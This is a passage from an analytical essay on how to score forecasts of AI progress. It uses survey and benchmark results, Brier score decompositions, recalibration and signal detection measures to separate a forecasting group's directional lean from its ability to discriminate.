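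Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results. About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. RE-Bench tests AI on open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 is the level set by human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
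|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

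On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average signed error is −6.6 points, so even these respondents forecast scores that were slightly too low on average. Most of that error comes from Cybench, and without it the average is −2.1. Some who forecast low scores on Cybench thought companies would be reluctant to report high ones, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. An error about what companies would disclose would look the same in the table as an error about capability.

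The intervals' average coverage was about right, at 77%, but this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. All 149 intervals for RE-Bench were compared with the same result, so the 87% coverage on that question mostly reflects where one number happened to fall. Epoch AI also seems to have calculated the OSWorld coverage before correcting the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Revenue was the largest miss. The median forecast was barely half the actual figure, and only 58% of the intervals included it. An outdated starting value explains part of the error. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the combined total at the end of that year closer to $6.4 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap. The rest came from underestimating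 growth, which was about 4.8-fold that year.

The forecast for public concern, by contrast, was more than three times too high. This question has no clear orientation, so it shouldn't count toward a lean about the pace of AI, but it does show that people can expect too little commercial success and too much public alarm at once. One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. Her errors were also the opposite of the pattern in the Metaculus tournament.

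A signed error can mean little when it comes from only a few questions. On the survey's yes-or-no questions, respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average signed error is −48 points. But if those probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three would still have happened about 12% of the time.

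News can change a group's lean within weeks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. Averaging the two sets gives a forecast that looks almost unbiased but doesn't represent either set.

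Epoch AI found that respondents with early and late timelines were about equally accurate on the five benchmarks. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 or earlier had a mean accuracy score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the rest. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

People's timelines are an imperfect guide to whether they lean high or low when forecasting benchmarks. Someone can expect human-level AI to be decades away and still forecast rapidly rising test scores, because they think the tests measure little of what matters. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who has short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer ones. An analyst who sorts people by their timelines may therefore miss the lean that affects their forecasting scores.

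### Too slow and too fast in 2025 and 2026

Expert panels continued to underestimate some benchmarks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In the wave from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecasts were for the best score, so the 2026 outcome can't be lower than 33%, and the experts' signed error for that year is at least 19 points on the slow side.

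The test was small, however. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 programming problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 14% is about two. The miss was real, but it amounted to about three problems. Four earlier models had solved only one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones.

In a later LEAP survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR estimates this length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting point of 1.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a model on 8 May that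 reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was therefore too low before the survey closed, and AI systems had more than seven months left to pass the other two. Superforecasters expected slightly more than experts here, the opposite of their order on the XPT's AI questions. A group's lean may therefore change relative to other groups as well as to events.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of several kinds of forecaster with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. His correction for the leaders, that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18, is in effect a shift test. The error is small in months, but the actual wait was up to three times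 the predicted one, which is twice the largest shift that Levermore tried.

The clearest case of a forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding and then surpass humans at everything within about a year. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). A score of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall score for 2025 was about 0.65. At that pace, a development the scenario placed ten months away would take about 15 months.

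The total again combines errors in both directions. The scenario had scores on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Progress on METR's measure of task length was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Another shortfall, in how much AI speeds up AI research, arose mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting level, so a mistake about the present can look like a directional bias about the future.

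The overall figure also depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The graders preferred to weight each category equally because they regard capabilities as more informative than computing power. This choice is reasonable, but it shifts the estimated lean by more than the differences that many group comparisons are meant to detect.

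By April 2026 the same forecasters were reporting the opposite surprise, that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). When they later regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace, up from 65%. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had been much too fast, and some of the predictions about computing power. Part of the rise may therefore come from the change in which predictions they graded. The scenario's largest error was now on public concern about AI, which forecasters in the AI Digest survey had overestimated.

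A scenario's grade also doesn't apply equally to everyone who wrote it. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that codes better than any human was 2030, compared with 2027 in the scenario. A pace of 65% fairly measures how far Kokotajlo's early view ran ahead of events in 2025, but applying it to Lifland would give him a lean toward fast progress that he had already tried to correct.

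## Calibration and resolution in the Murphy decomposition

A signed error shows which way a group leans, but not how much of its score the lean explains or whether the group could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Meteorologists face the same difficulty, because a forecaster can predict rain too often in general and still know better than others which days will be wet. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

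$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

### Deriving the identity

The Murphy decomposition groups questions by the probability the forecaster gave them. Group *k* contains *n<sub>k</sub>* questions with a forecast of *p<sub>k</sub>*, and *o<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those questions whose events happened. Across all *n* questions, that share is *o*.

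Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives the identity by comparing the original forecasts with two others. The recalibrated forecast replaces each *p<sub>k</sub>* with *o<sub>k</sub>*, the rate at which those events really happened. The constant forecast gives *o* to every question. If *B* is the Brier score, then

$$B_{\text{original}} = (B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{recalibrated}}) - (B_{\text{constant}} - B_{\text{recalibrated}}) + B_{\text{constant}}$$

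This is true of any three numbers, since the extra terms cancel. But each piece has a simple form. Within set *k*, a forecast of *p<sub>k</sub>* has an average squared error of (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *o<sub>k</sub>*)² + *o<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *o<sub>k</sub>*). Recalibration removes the first part and leaves the second. The constant forecast has the same second part, with (*o* − *o<sub>k</sub>*)² in place of the first. Over all questions, the constant forecast scores *o*(1 − *o*). Putting these together gives Murphy's formula:

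$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better despite its name, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Higher resolution is better. It is zero if events happened equally often in every set, and it grows as the sets' outcome rates move apart. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and ranges from zero when all or none of the events happen to 0.25 when half do. Two groups that answer the same questions have the same uncertainty, so any gap between their scores comes from reliability and resolution.

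Resolution differs slightly from discrimination. A forecaster who gives 10% to events that all happen and 90% to events that never happen has perfect resolution, because the outcome rates for the two sets are 100% and 0%. The forecasts are backwards, which Murphy's formula counts as very poor reliability.

Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that other proper scores, such as the logarithmic score, decompose in the same way as the Brier score.

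### Twenty questions in a fast period and a slow one

Suppose 14 of 20 oriented questions resolve "yes". Group F again gives every question 70%. Group S still expects slower progress, but unlike the earlier Group S, it can partly tell which questions will resolve "yes". It gives 60% to ten questions, all of which resolve "yes", and 20% to the other ten, four of which do.

F's forecasts form a single set, in which the forecast and the outcome rate are both 70%. Its reliability and resolution are zero, so its score is the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. S was 40 points too low on one set and 20 points too low on the other:

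$$\text{reliability} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 1.0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.4)^2 = 0.10$$

$$\text{resolution} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 - 0.7)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$$

S's score is 0.10 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.22, so F scores better even though it doesn't distinguish between any of the questions. If S had forecast 100% and 40% for its two sets, it would have sorted the questions the same way and scored 0.12.

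Now suppose progress is slow and only six of the events happen, all of them among the ten that S thought more likely. F's forecasts are 40 points too high. S's forecasts are exactly right for the first set and 20 points too high for the second.

| Period and group | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, group F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fast, group S | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
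| Slow, group F | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Slow, group S | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

F does slightly better than S in the first period but much worse than S in the second. The change in F's score comes entirely from reliability. S's resolution is the same in both periods.

That last result depends on using 14 and six, which are equally far from ten. If ten events had happened, all in S's first set, the same forecasts would have had a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible. If only two had happened, both in that set, the resolution would have been 0.01. Resolution therefore allows a fair comparison between groups that answered the same questions, but not between groups that forecast in different periods. Measures of sensitivity from signal detection, such as the ROC curve, depend less on how often the events happen.

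In real tournaments, too, the system with the highest discrimination can rank below the others. Merkle and Hartman decomposed the scores of four competing forecasting systems on 76 questions from the IARPA tournament. System 1 had the highest discrimination but the worst overall score, because it was also the worst calibrated. System 4 had the best calibration and the lowest discrimination, and it scored almost the same as System 1 (0.349 against 0.353 on Brier's doubled scale).

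### A separate term for the lean

The reliability term measures directional bias together with other calibration errors. A group that gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, and 10% to an equal number that happen 30% of the time, has a reliability of 0.04 but no directional bias, because it is equally overconfident in both directions.

The psychologist Frank Yates published a decomposition in 1982 that gives the lean a term of its own. With *p̄* for the average forecast,

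$$B = o(1-o) + (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \text{Var}(p) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p, y)$$

The first term is Murphy's uncertainty. The second is the squared lean, the square of the signed error. The variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one another, which reduces accuracy unless the differences follow the outcomes. The covariance measures how much the forecasts vary with the outcomes. It equals *o*(1 − *o*) times the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not, so a forecaster who gives every question the same probability has a covariance of zero.

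| Period and group | Lean | Squared lean | Variance | Twice the covariance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, group F | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Fast, group S | −30 points | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Slow, group F | +40 points | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Slow, group S | +10 points | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Only the lean changes between the two periods. It accounts for 0.09 of S's reliability of 0.10 in the fast period and 0.01 of the 0.02 in the slow one. The remaining 0.01 in each period arises because S was too cautious in separating its two sets. Its forecasts for them were 40 points apart, while the outcome rates were 60 points apart.

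Yates's term is more practical than Murphy's reliability for measuring a lean, because it needs only the average forecast and the outcome rate and doesn't require sorting forecasts into sets. It is better to report the difference between them unsquared, because a ten-point lean, such as an average forecast of 50% against an outcome rate of 40%, looks negligible when squared (0.01). As with any signed error, a higher forecast has to point in the same direction on every question, and opposite leans in different categories can cancel.

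Merkle and Hartman's results illustrate why orientation is needed. Shuffling the answer labels hides a consistent lean. With the labels shuffled, the squared-lean term was 0.004 to 0.006 across all four systems, while Murphy's measure of miscalibration was 0.136 to 0.198.

Experts can have a large directional bias and still discriminate well. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared lead researchers' predictions with their trials' results. On average, the researchers gave their trials a 59.6% chance of achieving the main result they sought, and 43.3% did. Yet a trial that succeeded had about a 77% chance of having received a higher forecast than one that failed.

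Their Brier score of 0.25 was nevertheless no better than the 0.246 from always forecasting the base rate of 43.3%, so someone ranking them by Brier score alone would conclude that they knew nothing useful about their own trials. Their lean of 16 points accounts for about 0.027 of the score. Subtracting 16 points from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.22, which is better than the constant forecast. The lean was far larger for forecasts of whether trials would close on time, which averaged 72.2% against an actual rate of 13.4%. The square of that lean is about 0.35, or two-thirds of the researchers' score of 0.52 on that question.

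### The recalibration test

An analyst can use recalibration to compare how good two groups' forecasts are once their directional bias is removed. This works because, as the forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction can in principle always improve reliability, but it can't improve resolution, since relabelling forecasts doesn't separate events that the forecaster had lumped together.

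The test begins by dividing the settled questions in two. On one part, the analyst fits a simple adjustment to each group's forecasts. A common choice has two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive *a* raises every forecast, which corrects a lean toward slow progress. A value of *b* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50% and corrects excessive caution, and a value between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence. The analyst then applies each group's adjustment to its forecasts on the other part and compares the scores. If one group still scores better, a lean or a general lack of confidence can't easily explain its advantage.

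Scoring on separate questions matters because any adjustment looks good on the questions used to fit it, and flexible ones look best. Siegert shows this with 27 annual forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last. The original forecasts scored 0.139. Replacing them with the outcome rates in five bins improved the score to 0.116, and a smooth two-number adjustment like the one above improved it to 0.128. The measured resolution was 0.125 with the first method and 0.113 with the second, although the forecasts were the same. Some of the difference may be real, but five freely chosen rates can also fit chance variation in 27 summers more closely than two numbers can.

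The XPT's four AI measures allow a version of the test. The earlier factor of 3.4 came from all four gaps at once. If the analyst instead estimates the factor from three measures and applies it to the fourth, for each measure in turn, the superforecasters' probabilities become 47% for QuALITY, 20% for MMLU, 28% for MATH and 7% for the Olympiad, all within seven percentage points of the experts'. If each actual result counts as an event that happened, the experts' Brier score is 0.58, and the superforecasters' is 0.82 before the adjustment and 0.58 after it. A single shift fitted to the other three measures is therefore enough to remove the experts' advantage.

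But this adjustment moves the superforecasters' probabilities toward the experts', not toward the outcomes. Fitting it to the outcomes would be useless here because all four events happened. The best adjustment for either group would raise every probability to 100%, so both groups would get a perfect score on the question left out.

The average of a group's forecasts can need recalibration even when the individual forecasts don't. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a coin chosen at random from two, one fair and one with heads on both sides. After seeing one toss land heads, a forecaster should give a two-thirds chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters have each seen a different toss land heads, the right combined answer is four-fifths, but their average is still two-thirds. If they saw the same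 toss, two-thirds is right. How far an analyst should push an average away from 50% therefore depends on how much information the members share. Superforecasters and AI specialists may differ in how much they share, so each group needs its own adjustment, because using the same one for both could favour one group.

### Intelligence analysts and stock analysts

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes measured calibration and discrimination in forecasts that intelligence analysts made as part of their jobs. They extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. In 2,013 of these, the analysts had used phrases such as "likely", which Mandel and Barnes converted into numerical probabilities. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and easy topics did not appear to be the main reason. The main fault was underconfidence, meaning that the stated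 probabilities were too close to 50%.

According to a Policy Options article on this line of research, intelligence organisations could remove much of the miscalibration by remapping the forecasts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that occurred from those that did not. Remapping could correct the junior analysts' underconfidence but could not give them that ability. Underconfidence also differs from a bias toward predicting slow or fast progress, because correcting it raises forecasts above 50% and lowers those below 50%.

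Ban and Mansour (2018) made the clearest attempt to separate individual bias from other differences in accuracy. In *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, they studied stock analysts' forecasts of quarterly company earnings. They had more than 430,000 forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 and about 100,000 for companies in the NASDAQ-100 (some companies are in both). For each quarter from 2010 to 2016, they used only earlier quarters to estimate how far each analyst's forecasts for a given company tended to be above or below the actual earnings. They then subtracted that bias from the analyst's new forecast and averaged the corrected forecasts.

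They also tried giving more weight to analysts who seemed likely to be accurate, based on factors such as their past errors and how recent their forecasts were. The table shows how much each method reduced error compared with the simple average for the median earnings report.

| Method | S&P 500 | NASDAQ-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing individual bias only | 14.7% | 22.2% |
| Weighting by expected accuracy only | 2.6% | 5.2% |
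| Both | 20.9% | 27.7% |

Ban and Mansour conclude that analysts differ only modestly in expertise but a good deal in bias. They compare bias to poor calibration, and prefer not to count a lack of bias as expertise because bias is easy to see and correct. It is surprising, then, that so much bias remained in forecasts on which large sums depend.

The contrast is smaller for the total size of the errors. On NASDAQ-100 companies, removing bias alone improved this measure by 12.8%, and weighting alone improved it by 12.1%. Removing bias clearly helped more for the typical report, but weighting helped about as much when large misses counted for more. The estimate of expertise also depends on their method of finding good analysts. In hindsight, at least one analyst had usually been very close to the result, and a better method might identify more of those analysts in advance.

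Ban and Mansour could learn a bias from past results and test the correction on later ones because the same analysts forecast the same companies quarter after quarter. This gave their study a large advantage over any comparison of AI forecasters, because nearly all the AI forecasts from 2021 and 2022 come from one or two rounds.

### Why small samples mislead

With few questions, Murphy's formula shows resolution even when the forecasts have none. Suppose someone assigns 20 questions at random to five different probabilities, and each event independently has a 70% chance of happening. The outcome rates at those five probabilities will differ by chance, and the measured resolution will average 0.042, nearly half of group S's 0.09. If the same person gives 20 different probabilities, each outcome rate is based on a single question, so the formula shows perfect resolution whatever the forecasts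 were.

Analysts usually avoid this extreme by rounding forecasts into bins, but the choice of bins affects the results. When Merkle and Hartman rounded to the nearest 10 points instead of the nearest five, discrimination and miscalibration each fell by about 0.02. The gap in discrimination between their two best systems was only 0.024.

Luck also makes calibration look worse than it is, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely see exactly the stated share of events happen in every bin. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard formula overestimates the reliability term, underestimates uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. For the same reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the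 score.

Ferro and Fricker proposed a correction that estimates how much the outcome rate in each bin varies by chance. In the fast period of the 20-question example, it changes S's reliability from 0.100 to 0.087 and its resolution from 0.090 to 0.088. The correction is small because S used only two probabilities. It also changes F's reliability from zero to −0.011, even though reliability is a squared distance and can't be negative. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can remove the biases completely.

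The correction also doesn't make estimates from a small sample precise. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) simulated 100 sets of 250 independent forecasts with a true resolution of 0.029. The standard estimate was too high by 0.003 on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that error. But individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.008 with either method, more than a quarter of the true value. The XPT had only 38 settled questions across all its subjects, and correlated outcomes can make the effective number even smaller.

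A newer method avoids choosing bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show why this matters with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, whose calibration plots look drastically different with nine, ten and eleven bins. Their method assumes only that events with higher forecasts should not happen less often than events with lower forecasts. It first orders the outcomes by forecast. Wherever the outcome rate falls as the forecast rises, it pools the neighbouring events and gives them their average rate, repeating this until the rates never fall.

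For example, suppose forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% have the outcomes no, yes, no, yes and yes. The event given 30% happened and the one given 40% didn't, so the method pools these two forecasts and gives each 50%. The recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The analyst uses these in place of Murphy's recalibrated forecasts and calculates the three components as before. Because the method can't reverse the order of the forecasts, forecasters get no credit for sorting questions backwards.

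On the rain forecasts, the method separated poor calibration from poor discrimination. The European weather centre's leading model scored 0.266, the worst of four forecasting methods and worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the outcome rate would have scored. But it discriminated better than a simple forecast based on past climate, which scored 0.234. After recalibration on the same data, the model would have scored 0.200 and the climate forecast 0.212.

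This only partly solves the problem of small samples. The five recalibrated forecasts in the example include two of 100% and one of 0%, each based on a single question. If 20 different forecasts were made at random and each event had a 70% chance of happening, the method would still show an average discrimination of about 0.027, compared with 0.042 from five bins. The error bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend also require cases to be independent, or at least interchangeable, which is probably not true of a set of AI benchmarks that all depend on the same advances in language models.

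Four benchmark questions are too few to decompose by any of these methods. If the analyst counts each actual result in the XPT as an event that happened, the outcome rate is 100%, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero. The experts' score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82 then consist entirely of the reliability term.

### The outcome rate belongs to one period

Another limitation, which even thousands of questions would not remove, is that nobody knew the outcome rate in advance. Murphy defined uncertainty using the rate "on the occasions of concern", which for AI means the particular years in which the questions settled. A constant forecast at that rate is a harder standard to meet than it looks, because in the fast period it required knowing that 70% of the events would happen. Group F's perfect reliability may therefore mean only that its forecasts leaned in the right direction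 this time.

The choice of comparison can also exaggerate what forecasters add. Siegert examined forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe, which rose over the period. On a score for continuous quantities, the forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures. It was only 0.043 when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, so nearly half of the apparent value came from a pattern anyone could have used.

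Randomly splitting the questions for the recalibration test leaves both parts in the same period, so the test can't show that the same adjustment will work in the next one. It can still show which group discriminated better, if there are enough questions. In the fast period, adding 30 points to each of S's forecasts improves its score from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the same adjustment in the slow period worsens its score from 0.14 to 0.29, though S would still beat F, which scores 0.37.

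*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly argues that training to correct a bias requires knowing its direction and size, because general warnings against overconfidence may produce underconfidence. Telling AI forecasters to expect faster progress because the forecasters of 2022 expected too little could also lead them to expect too much.

A directional bias can reverse over time. Ban and Mansour describe how stock analysts' forecasts drifted over three to four decades from slightly too high on balance to usually too low. A correction based on the early years and never updated would have lowered later forecasts that were already too low.

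## Signal detection and the bias, information and noise model

Because a group's lean can reverse between periods, it helps to have a measure of discrimination that the lean doesn't affect. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say "yes". Radiologists differ in this readiness. In a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America, its president noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that researchers later found part of the cause, which was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

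### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory places the evidence for each case on a single scale. For a forecaster, the evidence is how strongly everything they know suggests that an event will happen. Events that happen have more evidence on average than events that don't, but some happen with little warning, and some that look likely never happen. The forecaster says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. A "yes" is a hit if the event happens and a false alarm if it doesn't.

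A forecaster who lowers the threshold gets more hits and also more false alarms. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires better evidence. If the evidence follows a normal distribution for both kinds of event, with the same spread, two numbers describe the forecaster completely. With *H* the hit rate and *FA* the false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

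The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z* is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for events that happen and the average for events that don't. It is zero for someone who can't tell the two kinds of event apart. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those two averages. A negative value means the forecaster says "yes" readily, which on oriented questions is a lean toward fast progress.

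The percentage of correct answers mixes skill with bias. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a memory test in which people see a mixture of old and new faces. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. If the test has equal numbers of each, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Yet both have a *d′* of 2, meaning they tell old faces from new equally well, and their scores differ only because the second person has a lower threshold for calling a face old.

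### How the less sensitive group can win

Suppose that groups F and S now both have some discrimination, but F says "yes" to faster progress much more readily.

| | Group F | Group S |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.77 | 0.51 |
| Correct answers if 80% of events happen | 80% | 66% |
| Correct answers if 20% of events happen | 50% | 84% |

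In the fast period, when 80% of the events happen, F is right about 90% of those that happen and 40% of those that don't, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. S's is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. F, the less sensitive group, is therefore more accurate by 14 percentage points, though it does no better than someone who says "yes" to everything. F is more accurate than S whenever more than 62.5% of the events happen.

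If S lowered its threshold until its criterion matched F's, its hit rate would be 94% and its false alarm rate 50%. It would then be right on 85% of questions in the fast period and 59% in the slow one, and would beat F in both.

### The ROC curve

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of saying "yes" or "no". An analyst can count every forecast above some cut-off, such as 50%, as a "yes". Any single cut-off is arbitrary, so it is better to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The resulting line is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

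The area under this curve measures discrimination without depending on any one threshold. If the analyst picks at random one event that happened and one that didn't, the area is the chance that the event that happened had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone with no discrimination and 1 for someone who gives every event that happens a higher forecast than every event that doesn't. The 77% figure for the clinical-trial researchers in the previous section is such an area. When the two assumptions behind *d′* hold, the area equals Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns standard deviations back into a percentage. That gives 0.77 for group F and 0.86 for group S.

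Only the order of the forecasts affects the area under the ROC curve, so multiplying a group's odds by 3.4 on every question, as in the adjustment to the XPT superforecasters, would not change it. In the ten-question example, both versions of group D have an area of 1 in both worlds, although their Brier scores differ a great deal.

The area also depends less than resolution does on how many events happen. In the earlier 20-question example, S's area is 0.86 in both the fast and the slow period. It would have been 1 if only the ten events that S thought more likely had happened, and 0.78 if only two of those ten had happened. This difference is far smaller than the one in resolution.

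This independence from the level of the forecasts has a cost. The area ignores calibration, so it can't replace the Brier score.

### Asking which will rise most

An organiser can also design the question so that the threshold doesn't affect the answer. In a forced-choice task, each trial shows one signal along with one or more distractors, and the person picks the signal. They only have to compare the items, so it doesn't matter how much evidence they would need before saying "yes" to one. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the share of correct choices measures sensitivity alone, as long as people don't favour one of the positions in advance. Someone who guesses will be right half the time on average with two options, and a fifth of the time with five.

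For AI, the equivalent question is "Which of these five benchmarks will rise most by December?" A forecaster who expects fast progress everywhere adds roughly the same amount to all five forecasts, which doesn't change their order. If groups F and S were shown pairs of events, only one of which would happen, and had to pick that one, F would be right 77% of the time and S 86%, in both fast and slow periods.

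Analysts can also derive a ranking from ordinary forecasts. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The table compares the rises implied by the median forecasts with the actual rises, first in percentage points and then as a share of the gap between the starting score and 100%.

| Benchmark | Expected rise | Actual rise | Expected share of the gap | Actual share of the gap |
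|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 47% | 64% |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | 42% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 16.3 | 9.2 | 58% | 33% |
| FrontierMath | 16.0 | 16.7 | 21% | 22% |

Measured in points, the forecasts put five of the six pairs of benchmarks in the right order. They got one pair wrong by expecting a rise on SWE-Bench Verified that was only 0.3 points larger than on FrontierMath. This is encouraging but weak evidence of discrimination, since a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. Expecting the biggest rises where the starting scores were lowest would have put four pairs in the right order. The FrontierMath figures also combine answers given before and after the o3 announcement raised the benchmark's starting score, so the early respondents expected a larger rise than the table shows.

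The same forecasts get only three of the six pairs right when progress is measured as a share of the remaining gap, which is no better than guessing. Organisers should therefore choose the unit before anyone makes a forecast. Ranking questions are designed to exclude the overall pace, so they can't show who was right about it. A government deciding how soon to act needs to know the pace as well as the order.

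### Where AI forecasts break the assumptions

Stanislaw and Todorov particularly doubt the assumption that evidence is equally spread out for events that happen and events that don't. The assumption may well fail for AI, where the evidence for events that happen could be more spread out. Some developments are nearly certain a year ahead because a system has almost achieved them already, while others, such as Minerva's score on MATH, surprise almost everyone.

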